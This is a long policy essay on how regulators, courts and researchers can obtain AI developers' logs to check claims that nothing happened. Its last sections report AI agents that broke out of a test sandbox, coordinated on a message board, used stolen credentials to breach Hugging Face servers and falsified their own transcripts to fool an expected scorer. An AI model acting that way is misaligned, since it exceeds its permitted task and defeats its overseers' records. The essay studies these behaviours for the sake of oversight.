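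GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) likewise counts near misses as incidents. Both of GovAI's extensions would have brought the summer's break-ins within the rules, but a developer still has to notice a near miss before it can report one. GovAI also wants lawmakers to specify which data developers must preserve and to require independent investigations of serious cases. Those investigations help only after a report has arrived. Of GovAI's proposals, data preservation would probably help most with incidents the developer missed, because somebody could search the old logs again with a better monitor.

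Authorities can also learn of incidents from users and victims, though a victim has to notice something first. A regulator could also require regular reports from every developer, including those with no incidents to report. A useful report would include how many runs took place, how many the company searched, and how many planted cases its monitors found. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, by default every three months, whether or not an incident has occurred. But the developer writes the summary, and it need not include any of those figures.

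### Subpoenas under older laws

American state attorneys general already have broad powers to demand records, and they used them after the Hugging Face attack. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI. California issued its own at the end of September, which the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes as part of a formal investigation into the attack. Duball cites press reports that the Federal Trade Commission was preparing to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers.

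California thus demanded records about an incident that its AI safety law had not required OpenAI to report. On 17 November, Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that the state had sued the company over allegedly deceptive safety claims. A lawsuit also lets the state seek records through the court.

But subpoenas usually come after an incident is public. The subpoena from the Alabama Attorney General (2026) defines the "July 2026 Intrusion" partly by events that OpenAI had described in a blog post. It also covers events "relating to" those in the post, which should include much that OpenAI left out, but an unrelated break-in that OpenAI never mentioned would probably fall outside the definition. A subpoena also can't recover a log that the company deleted before receiving it, so general legal powers don't remove the need for rules on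 retention.

### What the full Cruise video showed

Regulators of self-driving cars have had more practice at demanding original records. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over.

American carmakers and operators must report serious crashes involving automated driving to the federal road safety agency, the NHTSA, within a day and update the report after ten days. Cruise filed both reports, but neither mentioned that its car had dragged the woman. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which General Motors and Cruise hired to investigate, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October.

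The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued Cruise's driverless permits, met the company that day too. The DMV says the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise didn't mention any further movement. Cruise insisted at first that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel concluded that staff had tried to play all of it but that a poor internet connection had probably prevented officials from seeing it properly. The staff had decided to rely on the video instead of describing what happened, so nobody told the officials about the dragging.

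The DMV heard about the second movement from another government agency and asked Cruise for the complete footage, which arrived on 13 October. Up to the first stop, the video showed a robotaxi hitting someone whom another driver had thrown in front of it, and many human drivers might have done no better. The omitted part raised a different safety question because it showed the car driving on with the person underneath. Cruise later traced this to its software, which had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and so made the car pull over. The same fault could have affected other cars, and Cruise recalled 950 of them in November.

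The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 11 days after receiving the full video. It said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The chief executive resigned in November. In 2024, Cruise settled with the NHTSA for $1.5 million over incomplete reports and with California's utilities regulator for $112,500. Cruise also admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

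The three payments total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company of Cruise's size. Losing its permits hurt the company far more. An AI authority that could only fine a developer $1 million would have less influence than the DMV had over Cruise. The Commons committee lists the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment as one of the gaps in British law.

The Cruise crash supports sending regulators the original record along with the written report, since officials with the full video on 3 October would not have needed a tip from another agency. It is less helpful on missed incidents, because a badly injured woman was lying in a city street with police and firefighters present, and Cruise could not have overlooked the crash or left it unreported. There may be no witnesses when a model breaks into a server during a test.

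### The Commons committee's request to Anthropic

Britain has tested what a public body with much weaker powers can obtain. METR's November study of AI research at Anthropic was published with most of its most informative evidence redacted. Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the missing material.

Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* that Byrne's letter set a deadline of 4 December. It asked for the full report, or for access to the omitted material in some other form, and for the basis of each redaction. The redacted passages included indicators of algorithmic progress, detailed analyses of what might slow development, and projections of future model results.

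On the day of the deadline, Anthropic refused to provide the unredacted report or the omitted information. White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, wrote in the letter *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White gave this one reason for all the redactions and wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." White described this as a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess, called METR's findings serious, and said the committee was right to examine the subject.

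Byrne replied the same day with a second letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), asking for a copy in confidence by Friday 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but argued that Anthropic could still show it privately to a parliamentary committee. Byrne added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

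Byrne's second request is harder to refuse on the grounds Anthropic gave. White warned that other developers would learn from the material, but that would require someone to publish or leak it. Anthropic could still argue that a committee of MPs and their staff is not secure enough, but White didn't make that argument in the letter. A compromise, such as letting a few members read the report in a supervised room, would test whether secrecy is the real obstacle.

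A Commons committee can formally order people to produce papers and records, but it has trouble enforcing the order. The House last fined anyone in 1666. In 2019, it found the political strategist Dominic Cummings in contempt for refusing to give evidence to a committee, but only formally admonished him. An order is also harder to apply to a company with its headquarters and records in California than to someone in Britain.

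Committees have occasionally succeeded by pressing an individual. In November 2018, another Commons committee wanted internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed. The founder of Six4Three, an app company that was suing Facebook, had copies and was visiting London. The committee ordered him to hand them over, and he did. It published about 250 pages on 5 December. The case shows that the power can work, but it also gives Anthropic some reason to worry that a committee might publish confidential papers.

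British ministers have few other powers they could use instead. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September, the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked the AI minister what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face attack. By November, Byrne's committee was listing mandatory incident reporting and statutory access to models among the things Britain still lacked. The committee had asked only for the unredacted version of a finished report, which is much less than the raw logs behind it.

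### Capacity, leaks and overreach

A sceptic may doubt that a government could make sense of the logs. Few public agencies could search hundreds of millions of transcripts, as Anthropic did, and a small random sample would provide little information about rare incidents.

An authority can instead ask for a complete list of test runs, compare it with the cloud provider's records, and start with the runs that had internet access. It can also require the developer to run a monitor of the authority's choice, and it can plant cases to measure how often the monitor detects them. The UK institute's work shows that a government can recruit people capable of this, although the Commons committee warns that Britain will have to retain and refresh those skills.

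Some proposals would place officials inside the companies. The American proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) calls for dedicated examiners, modelled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. Federal agencies would also define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. An examiner with a permanent right to inspect could search for incidents the developer had missed, so oversight would depend much less on the developer's own findings. But officials who spend years in one company may come to share its views, and governments would have to compete with AI companies for qualified staff.

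Leaks are a more serious objection. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a US government report, warns that outside access can endanger trade secrets, the controls that prevent misuse of a model, and the privacy of people in the data. Hackers have stolen sensitive government records before, including background-check records on about 21.5 million people in the US Office of Personnel Management breaches that came to light in 2015. A central archive of AI transcripts containing working attack methods and victims' passwords would be an attractive target.

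NTIA recommends vetting the people who get access, monitoring and limiting what they can do, and giving them an interface instead of copies. Officials could also search the logs on the company's own machines and take away only the entries they need as evidence. These precautions would reduce the risk but not remove it. They also limit what the public can see. SB 53, for example, exempts incident reports from California's public records law, which protects sensitive details but leaves readers relying on officials' judgment, much as they now rely on METR's.

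Companies also have reason to fear that officials will use these powers too broadly or for political ends. When Alabama announced its subpoena, it accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight" before the company had produced the records. An attorney general seeking publicity could demand far more than an investigation needs, including the conversations of ordinary users.

American companies can challenge a subpoena in court, and a European request for information must state its legal basis and purpose. A law on AI logs could go further and require a judge's approval before officials read users' conversations, but give them easier access to transcripts of a company's internal tests. Most of the 2026 break-ins happened in tests, so officials would still get much of what they need. Not all developers see more regulation as overreach. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after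 its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. A large company may also like rules that its smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

The power to demand logs from a developer is of little use when the developer has none. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where the developer can't see what it does. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers in June that such models could power a computer worm (a program that spreads by itself) that adapts its strategy as it moves between devices. The paper calls for independent incident reporting that covers open models and AI agents. To investigate such a worm, an authority would need records from the infected machines and the networks between them.

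## View four: injured people and independent researchers can obtain the logs

Supporters of this view want injured people and independent researchers to be able to obtain original records, through the courts or through laws on research access. A newspaper that believes a chatbot copied its articles, or a family that blames one for a death, owes the developer nothing and has a strong reason to look for what the developer missed. By contrast, METR needs Anthropic's goodwill to keep its access, and an attorney general has many other cases to pursue. Academic researchers usually have less at stake than injured people, but they build careers on findings that companies would not have published.

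### What a court can order

In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant records from the other before trial through a process called discovery. Discovery has to be proportionate, so a judge weighs the cost and intrusion against the value of the evidence. The parties can also question witnesses under oath and subpoena people outside the case. Subpoenas are especially useful for testing a company's claim that something didn't happen, because they can reach records the company doesn't control. Someone suing the firm in Zhao's email example could subpoena delivery records from the companies that received its emails.

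But a plaintiff must first file a complaint with enough facts to make the claim plausible. The organisations that hadn't noticed Anthropic's models in their systems could not have sued until Anthropic told them about the break-ins. Lawsuits are therefore mostly a way to check a developer's account of an incident somebody already suspects.

A company must preserve relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) covers electronic records lost after that point. The judge can act if the company failed to take reasonable steps to keep a record and the other side can't get the same information elsewhere. If the loss also harms the other side's case, the judge may order measures no stronger than necessary to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. The judge may presume that the lost record was unfavourable to the company, or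 decide the whole case against it, only after finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of the evidence and was not merely careless.

A developer that routinely deletes test transcripts after 30 days does not break this rule if it has no reason to expect a lawsuit. A letter from a victim's lawyer on day 29 would require the developer to keep the relevant transcripts, but the victim would have to learn of the incident before then.

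### When a missing entry is evidence

Federal Rule of Evidence 803(7) allows a party to use the absence of an entry as evidence that an event did not occur, if the organisation regularly kept records of such events. For example, a bank that enters every deposit in a ledger can use the rule to show that a customer made no deposit on 4 March. The other side can keep the evidence out by showing that the source or the circumstances make it untrustworthy.

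Suppose a developer tells a court that it has "no record of misuse" by a certain customer. If the record is its file of confirmed misuse cases, the comparison with the bank fails. The developer opens a case only when a monitor flags a conversation and a reviewer agrees, so it regularly records only the misuse it detects. If it has a 30% chance of detecting a customer's misuse, finding no case in the file multiplies the odds of misuse by 0.7. Finding no entry in a ledger that captures 999 of every 1,000 deposits would multiply the odds that a deposit was made by 0.001.

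The customer's complete transcripts would give the developer better evidence. If it logged and kept every prompt, and none contains a request for help with a cyberattack, that is strong evidence that the customer made no such request through that account. The developer lacks this evidence if it deleted the prompts after 30 days or had agreed not to store them.

A plaintiff can also use the rule against the developer. If the company logs every decision its reviewers make, and the log has no decision for an alert raised in May, that is evidence that nobody reviewed the alert. The auditor in Zhao's example reasoned the same way about the email of 6 March.

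The rule decides whether a jury may consider the evidence, not how much weight it should have. It applies to routine records, so it would probably not cover a search that a developer ran after someone sued. The developer could still present the search through a witness, and the other side could then ask that witness about the transcripts the search left out.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

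The largest dispute over AI logs so far began as a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other news organisations later joined the litigation. Part of the case concerns how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles in its answers. In January 2024, OpenAI called such reproduction "a rare bug". Testing whether it is rare requires a large set of ordinary conversations as well as examples of the bug.

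On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all chat logs it would otherwise delete. The order included chats that users had chosen to delete, and OpenAI called keeping them an invasion of users' privacy. OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended that September, after the two sides reached an agreement.

The newspapers had meanwhile asked for logs, initially of 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. By July 2025 they wanted 120 million, but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with identifying details removed, while keeping the right to ask for more. OpenAI drew the sample at random from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, excluding those of its business and education customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

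In October, OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Judge Wang rejected this on 7 November and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case. In a later brief, OpenAI (2025) argued that disclosure on this scale could not be proportionate. The newspapers, filing jointly as News Plaintiffs (2025), dismissed the privacy concern as a pretext.

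District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), he reasoned that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, and that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order on the use of the logs were enough to protect their privacy. He also found that chats copying nothing could still matter to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair, and that no legal authority required a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. Stein was reviewing Wang's rulings for error, not deciding the question afresh, and found them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law" (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*).

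The National Law Review article also explains why the newspapers might distrust a search run by OpenAI. When one party controls the search tool and decides what counts as a match, the other can't check whether the results are complete. Anthropic's July 2026 search, which missed a set of transcripts, shows that even a company acting in good faith can run an incomplete search. The unrelated chats are also needed to measure how rare copying is. If OpenAI is right that 99.99% of the chats are unrelated, up to 2,000 in the sample could involve the plaintiffs' work. Across 20 billion conversations, the same share would be up to two million.

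OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation. Judge Wang called the result "unusable". A less redacted version followed on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. News Plaintiffs (2026) complain that it still hid some of their names and web domains, which made searching harder. Redactions like these cause a search to find fewer of the relevant chats, even though every chat is still in the sample.

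In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to block the copying of protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). If the filter works, later logs would understate how often the model copied protected text before then. But the older logs contain no conversations in which ChatGPT looked up articles online, so each set is useful for a different part of the case.

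### The argument over missing chats

On 9 July 2026, the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI. Their motion alleges that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began and kept deleting them after the order of May 2025. Judge Wang said at a hearing in February that OpenAI's compliance with that order was still an issue. According to the motion, the deletions forced OpenAI to replace more than a million of the 20 million chats in the sample, and a processing error led it to replace another 731,402.

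The losses matter because people choose which chats to delete, and someone who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be more likely to delete the evidence. Random losses would hardly matter, since 18 million random chats are nearly as informative as 20 million. The sample had this weakness from the start because it excluded deleted and temporary chats, as the law firm Anderson Kill notes. This is a serious gap for claims about deliberate misuse, since a person planning a crime has good reason to use a temporary chat.

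The motion's other main allegation is that OpenAI misled the court about what it could search. In May 2025, an OpenAI employee, Vincent Monaco, declared that the company's existing systems could not search a large set of logs for specific content. Judge Wang later ordered a second deposition of Monaco because he had been poorly prepared for the first. The newspapers say his testimony in April 2026 showed that OpenAI had long had tools that could do this, and that it had already removed personal details from a set of 78 million conversations. Much of the testimony is blacked out in the public version, so readers can't easily judge how directly it contradicts the declaration.

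OpenAI denies wrongdoing, and its spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). It told the newspapers in May 2026 that the 78 million chats had been available for them to inspect since April 2025, and it had earlier described the set as incomplete and unrepresentative. In August, OpenAI told the court that the newspapers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case" (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*).

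The newspapers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to treat it as established that the logs show substantial and systematic copying. They rely on Rule 37(e) and on the separate rule against disobeying court orders, which does not require proof that a company meant to destroy evidence. OpenAI's page on the case lists several of the year's rulings in its favour but no decision on this motion, so it is probably still pending. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported on 2 November that the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether either side can win without a trial.

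Whoever wins, the case shows that a court can obtain facts that are not in any transcript. A judge ordered an OpenAI employee to come back, and the newspapers questioned him under oath and learned which datasets and tools the company had.

### Chat logs after a death

Families who sue over a death usually need one person's conversations. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They had already found thousands of pages of his chats on his phone. They say in their complaint that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that the complaint quoted the chats selectively, that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use. It gave the court the transcripts under seal.

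Both sides' counts could be accurate, because each side chose what to count. The judge can read the conversations in order and see what the model wrote after each warning. The chats alone would not show whether anyone at OpenAI saw the flags, or why the system let the conversations continue. To find that out, the family would need alert logs, reviewers' records and testimony from staff.

A family without the phone is in a weaker position. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. Much of what the estate knew came from videos of his chats that he had posted online, and the estate said OpenAI had declined to provide the full history. A developer has some reason to hesitate, because the conversations were Soelberg's rather than his mother's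 and he could no longer consent. Releasing a dead user's chats to anyone with a grievance would be a bad policy. The estate can reply that a judge can limit who reads the chats, and that without their release only OpenAI could say what the unposted ones contained.

Discovery can be painful for families too. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of the people who attended their son's memorial. The family's lawyers called the request harassment. A defendant is entitled to explore other explanations for a death, but some families may decide not to sue because they don't want to face such questions.

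One person's logs can disprove a claim that safeguards worked in that person's case, or that a product never behaves in a certain way, but they can't show how common the behaviour is. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Testing that estimate would require a random sample like the one the newspapers have. A protective order in their copyright case covers those logs, so a bereaved family would normally need its own court order.

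### What researchers can obtain

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to obtain data without suing. Article 40 applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. Researchers can request publicly accessible data directly from the company. Vetted researchers can also request internal data through a national regulator, often Ireland's because many companies have their European headquarters there. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure, and publish their results free of charge. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. A company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a security risk.

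The rules for internal data took effect on 29 October 2025. The first penalties came in December 2025, when the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. It had reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok on similar grounds in October.

Article 40 fits AI developers poorly. It covers AI features within designated services, and the Commission opened an investigation into X's chatbot, Grok, under the Act in January 2026. A separate chatbot is covered only if it is designated itself, however many users it has. Researchers could plausibly ask a designated service for figures on flagged conversations and the reviewers' decisions, which would help them test a claim that moderation catches most misuse. Transcripts of a developer's internal security tests would be much harder to obtain, since the Act regulates services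 offered to the public.

Users can also donate their own data. European law gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and the main chatbots have an export button. Donors may remove embarrassing chats first, and very few people who misuse a model will donate evidence of it. People who have had a bad experience are probably keener to take part. Donated chats are therefore useful for finding harms that a company says never happen, but poor for estimating how common those harms are.

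Researchers can keep their own logs instead of relying on the developer's. For the WildChat dataset, published in 2024, a team that included researchers at the Allen Institute for AI offered free access to OpenAI's models to people who agreed to share their chats, and recorded about a million conversations. Because the team ran the service, it had a record independent of OpenAI's, but that record didn't cover people using ChatGPT itself.

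The last route is to test the model directly. Researchers who probe a model for dangerous behaviour may break its terms of use, lose their accounts or be sued. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour in which developers would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and would protect their accounts from suspension. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but companies can still sue, and it is less clear whether the policy covers tests for harmful answers. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting such tests from the ban on bypassing digital locks.

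| Route | Records it can reach | Claims of absence it can contest | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit over one user | That user's chats, with alerts and staff records about the account | That safeguards worked in this case; that the product never does something | How often it happens to others |
| Lawsuit over a product's general behaviour | A large sample of chats | That a certain output is rare | Deleted and temporary chats; very rare events |
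| Article 40 | Public data; internal data, often aggregate, about a designated service | That a service poses no serious risk, or that moderation works | Internal tests; services without a designation |
| Data donation | Volunteers' chats | That a harm never occurs in ordinary use | Deliberate misuse; reliable rates |
| Protected testing | New transcripts of the current model | That a model lacks an ability, or that nobody can bypass a filter | Past events |

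None of these routes is a good way to show that nothing happened. Even if a perfect search of all 20 million ChatGPT conversations found no case of some behaviour, the rule of three would still allow up to 3,000 cases among 20 billion conversations.

### Fishing, cost and delay

Lawyers call a demand for records a fishing expedition when the person making it hopes to find a complaint rather than prove one. Critics can say that about this request because nearly all of the 20 million conversations were written by people with no connection to the newspapers. Courts require a plausible complaint, which keeps out the most speculative cases, and a judge can shrink the request, as happened here. But if the rule allowed only chats shown to be relevant, the developer would decide which ones qualified. A fairer compromise might be for a neutral expert to hold the whole sample and run searches for both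 sides. Letting fewer people read the chats would also help, because researchers have measured real privacy risks in chat data.

The objection about cost is harder to answer. O'Brien and Noveck report that the Times has spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies, including one against Perplexity. OpenAI says its work on discovery has taken hundreds of hours and millions of dollars. Few injured people could afford anything close to that. Lawyers may take a case in return for a share of the damages, and several plaintiffs can share evidence, as the news organisations do. Neither arrangement helps much when the harm is small or the damages are uncertain, and an academic who only wants to check a company's claim has no damages to offer a lawyer.

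The newspapers got a usable sample almost 25 months after the first complaint, and by then its most recent chats were more than a year old. Litigation is too slow to help anyone decide whether to trust a model due for release next week, but it can still establish what a company knew in 2023 if someone secures the logs in time. An early preservation order is therefore worth having even if the argument about access takes years.

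Plaintiffs are partisan as well. The newspapers would benefit if a judge found that ChatGPT copies them systematically, just as OpenAI benefits from calling the copying rare. OpenAI says the plaintiffs failed to disclose that their own lawyers had funded a study, that the court granted OpenAI's motion about it in October 2026, and that the plaintiffs withdrew the study. It also accuses the Times of deleting evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models. A court has an advantage over a blog post or a company report because each side can challenge the other's evidence in front of a judge. This has worked in other cases, including litigation over Tesla's driver-assistance software and the British Post Office's accounting system.

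The public may still learn little, because protective orders keep most of the records confidential and many cases settle. Anthropic, for example, settled with book authors before trial, agreeing to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books. If the newspapers and OpenAI settle too, the lawyers and experts who searched the chats may never be free to publish how often the "rare bug" occurred.

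## What outsiders could establish from OpenAI's logs of the Hugging Face attack

Contracted evaluators usually read records the developer has chosen, and supporters of compulsory access doubt that anyone can reach a sound verdict that way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a good test of this because METR and Redwood Research began with a small selection of OpenAI's logs of the attack on Hugging Face, measured how much it left out, and later got most of the missing transcripts.

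### The attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a string of text as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. On 8 July, some of them began leaving one another messages on Artifactory, the server from which they could install software. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and about 700 joined the attack that followed. The agents found a way onto the internet, and on 10 July one of them discovered working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to Fortune's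 *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, and it disclosed its part on 21 July.

### Six days and seven questions

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR used about $400,000 of free credit for OpenAI's models.

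METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark itself contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question.

OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts METR read date from 7 July or later. METR agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. It also agreed not to examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

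METR could not query the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. It could ask for data from OpenAI's infrastructure but could not look there itself.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 of the more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought in METR's private version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. The published report also omits some details of how OpenAI trained and used the research model. METR states at the top that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR gave no such assurance to readers of its later study at Anthropic.

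### A selection with about 30% of the activity

On the first visit, METR received about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the message board. After METR asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and, late on the last day, a full copy of the board. The full copy had 1.2 million entries but just over 70,000 separate messages and files, because the agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces.

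OpenAI had chosen these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. That is a sensible way to learn how the agents broke in but a poor way to count how many took part, because the search would mostly return attackers. It could also miss agents that had found something useful on the board and never touched Hugging Face.

During the second visit, METR checked how much was missing from the transcripts. It drew 100 messages at random from the board, leaving out file fragments, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR traced only three of them. OpenAI later traced six of the 15 with a more detailed search. It also repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25%. Allowing for matches the search had missed, OpenAI estimated that the selection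 of transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity.

On 3 August, METR proposed a list of datasets that would make it more confident that it had seen everything relevant, but said it was happy to go ahead without them if it could describe the gaps clearly. OpenAI chose to go ahead without them because collecting the data would have taken substantial extra time. METR's draft of 7 August warned that the transcripts it had seemed to contain only a minority of the relevant activity. On 12 August, OpenAI invited METR back to read a fuller set. METR's freedom to describe the gap probably helped bring about that invitation, since few companies would want such a warning in a report they were about to call independent.

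The new set had 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the old set, and the two sets together had about 1,300. OpenAI selected the new set by searching ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the message board's address. An outsider can judge a rule like this because it includes every recorded agent that handled the address, whether or not its behaviour looks suspicious.

This changed METR's understanding a good deal. After the second visit, METR had still been very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. Now it could trace almost any message to its writer, and so work out which agent had organised each project. METR had previously thought "PHASEONE", which appeared in many messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was actually the name of an agent, and one of that agent's successors had assigned work to many of the others.

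METR also learned on the third visit that agents had succeeded in altering some of their own transcripts. Both the new records and the extra time helped it find this. If alterations were as common in the first 285 transcripts as in the full set, METR already had about 20 altered transcripts and had not noticed. It found the alterations after following up an earlier search for deception.

If METR had stopped on 7 August, much of what it wrote about individual agents would still have been sound, because a few authentic transcripts are enough to show that agents shared stolen credentials or knew they were exceeding their task. But METR would have had much less basis for saying how many agents took part or who led them.

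### Tracing 100 messages

METR repeated its test on the larger set with an improved method. It drew another 100 messages from 7 to 13 July and had an AI agent search every transcript for the action that produced each one. The search found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found an agent that wrote the message, or probably did, but not the action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or a reset had wiped part of it. It could not find a writer for the remaining message.

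METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts record a bit over 90% of it. A sample of 100 leaves some room for error. METR traced 99 of the 100 messages to an agent and found 93 actions in the transcripts, which give 95% lower confidence limits of about 95% and 87%, respectively. METR separately estimated that resets had erased 3–4% of the agents' activity, which is consistent with these results.

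METR compared records from two different systems, as Zhao's auditor did with the agent's log and the mail gateway. This is much better than relying on a developer's assurance that it has handed over everything. But the board was not a fully independent record, because OpenAI held both records. OpenAI also copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that ran it, so the agents could have deleted or changed messages before the copy was made. In transcripts that end before 19 July, METR saw agents try to do this but never succeed. METR thinks important changes are unlikely.

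The test also provides little evidence about agents that communicated elsewhere. Some used other parts of Artifactory, outside services or even Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that agents sent through Artifactory. METR had a similar impression but did not check the figure carefully. METR can therefore be fairly confident about what agents on the board did, but less confident that no other agents were involved. It says that a small fraction of the activity may have come from models other than the two it identified.

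### Transcripts that the agents had altered

Even a complete set of transcripts may contain false entries. METR found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, that the agents had altered part of the record so that it showed a false command or result. One transcript shows a simple test command followed by a word that the command could not have produced.

The agents did this because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. METR found no sign that they tried to manipulate their chain of thought. All the alterations it found were small, obvious experiments, and the transcripts recorded the steps the agents had to take to prepare them. METR also found no agent that had managed to erase earlier entries. But it can't rule out subtler changes, and its search missed some known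 cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. METR expects the true share to be somewhat above 7%.

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their logs, but says none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

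The 96 transcripts appear to contradict this claim of absence. METR found the false entries in the transcripts it received, which it distinguishes from the local log files that agents could edit to no effect. OpenAI's sentence could still be true if its monitors read a different log, or if OpenAI had not observed the cases that METR found. The second explanation would be a little odd, because METR had sent OpenAI a draft with its new findings a week earlier. Someone with access to both kinds of log could settle this by comparing them for a few of the 96 runs. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking the report's claims was outside the agreed scope.

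### Readers from the same model family

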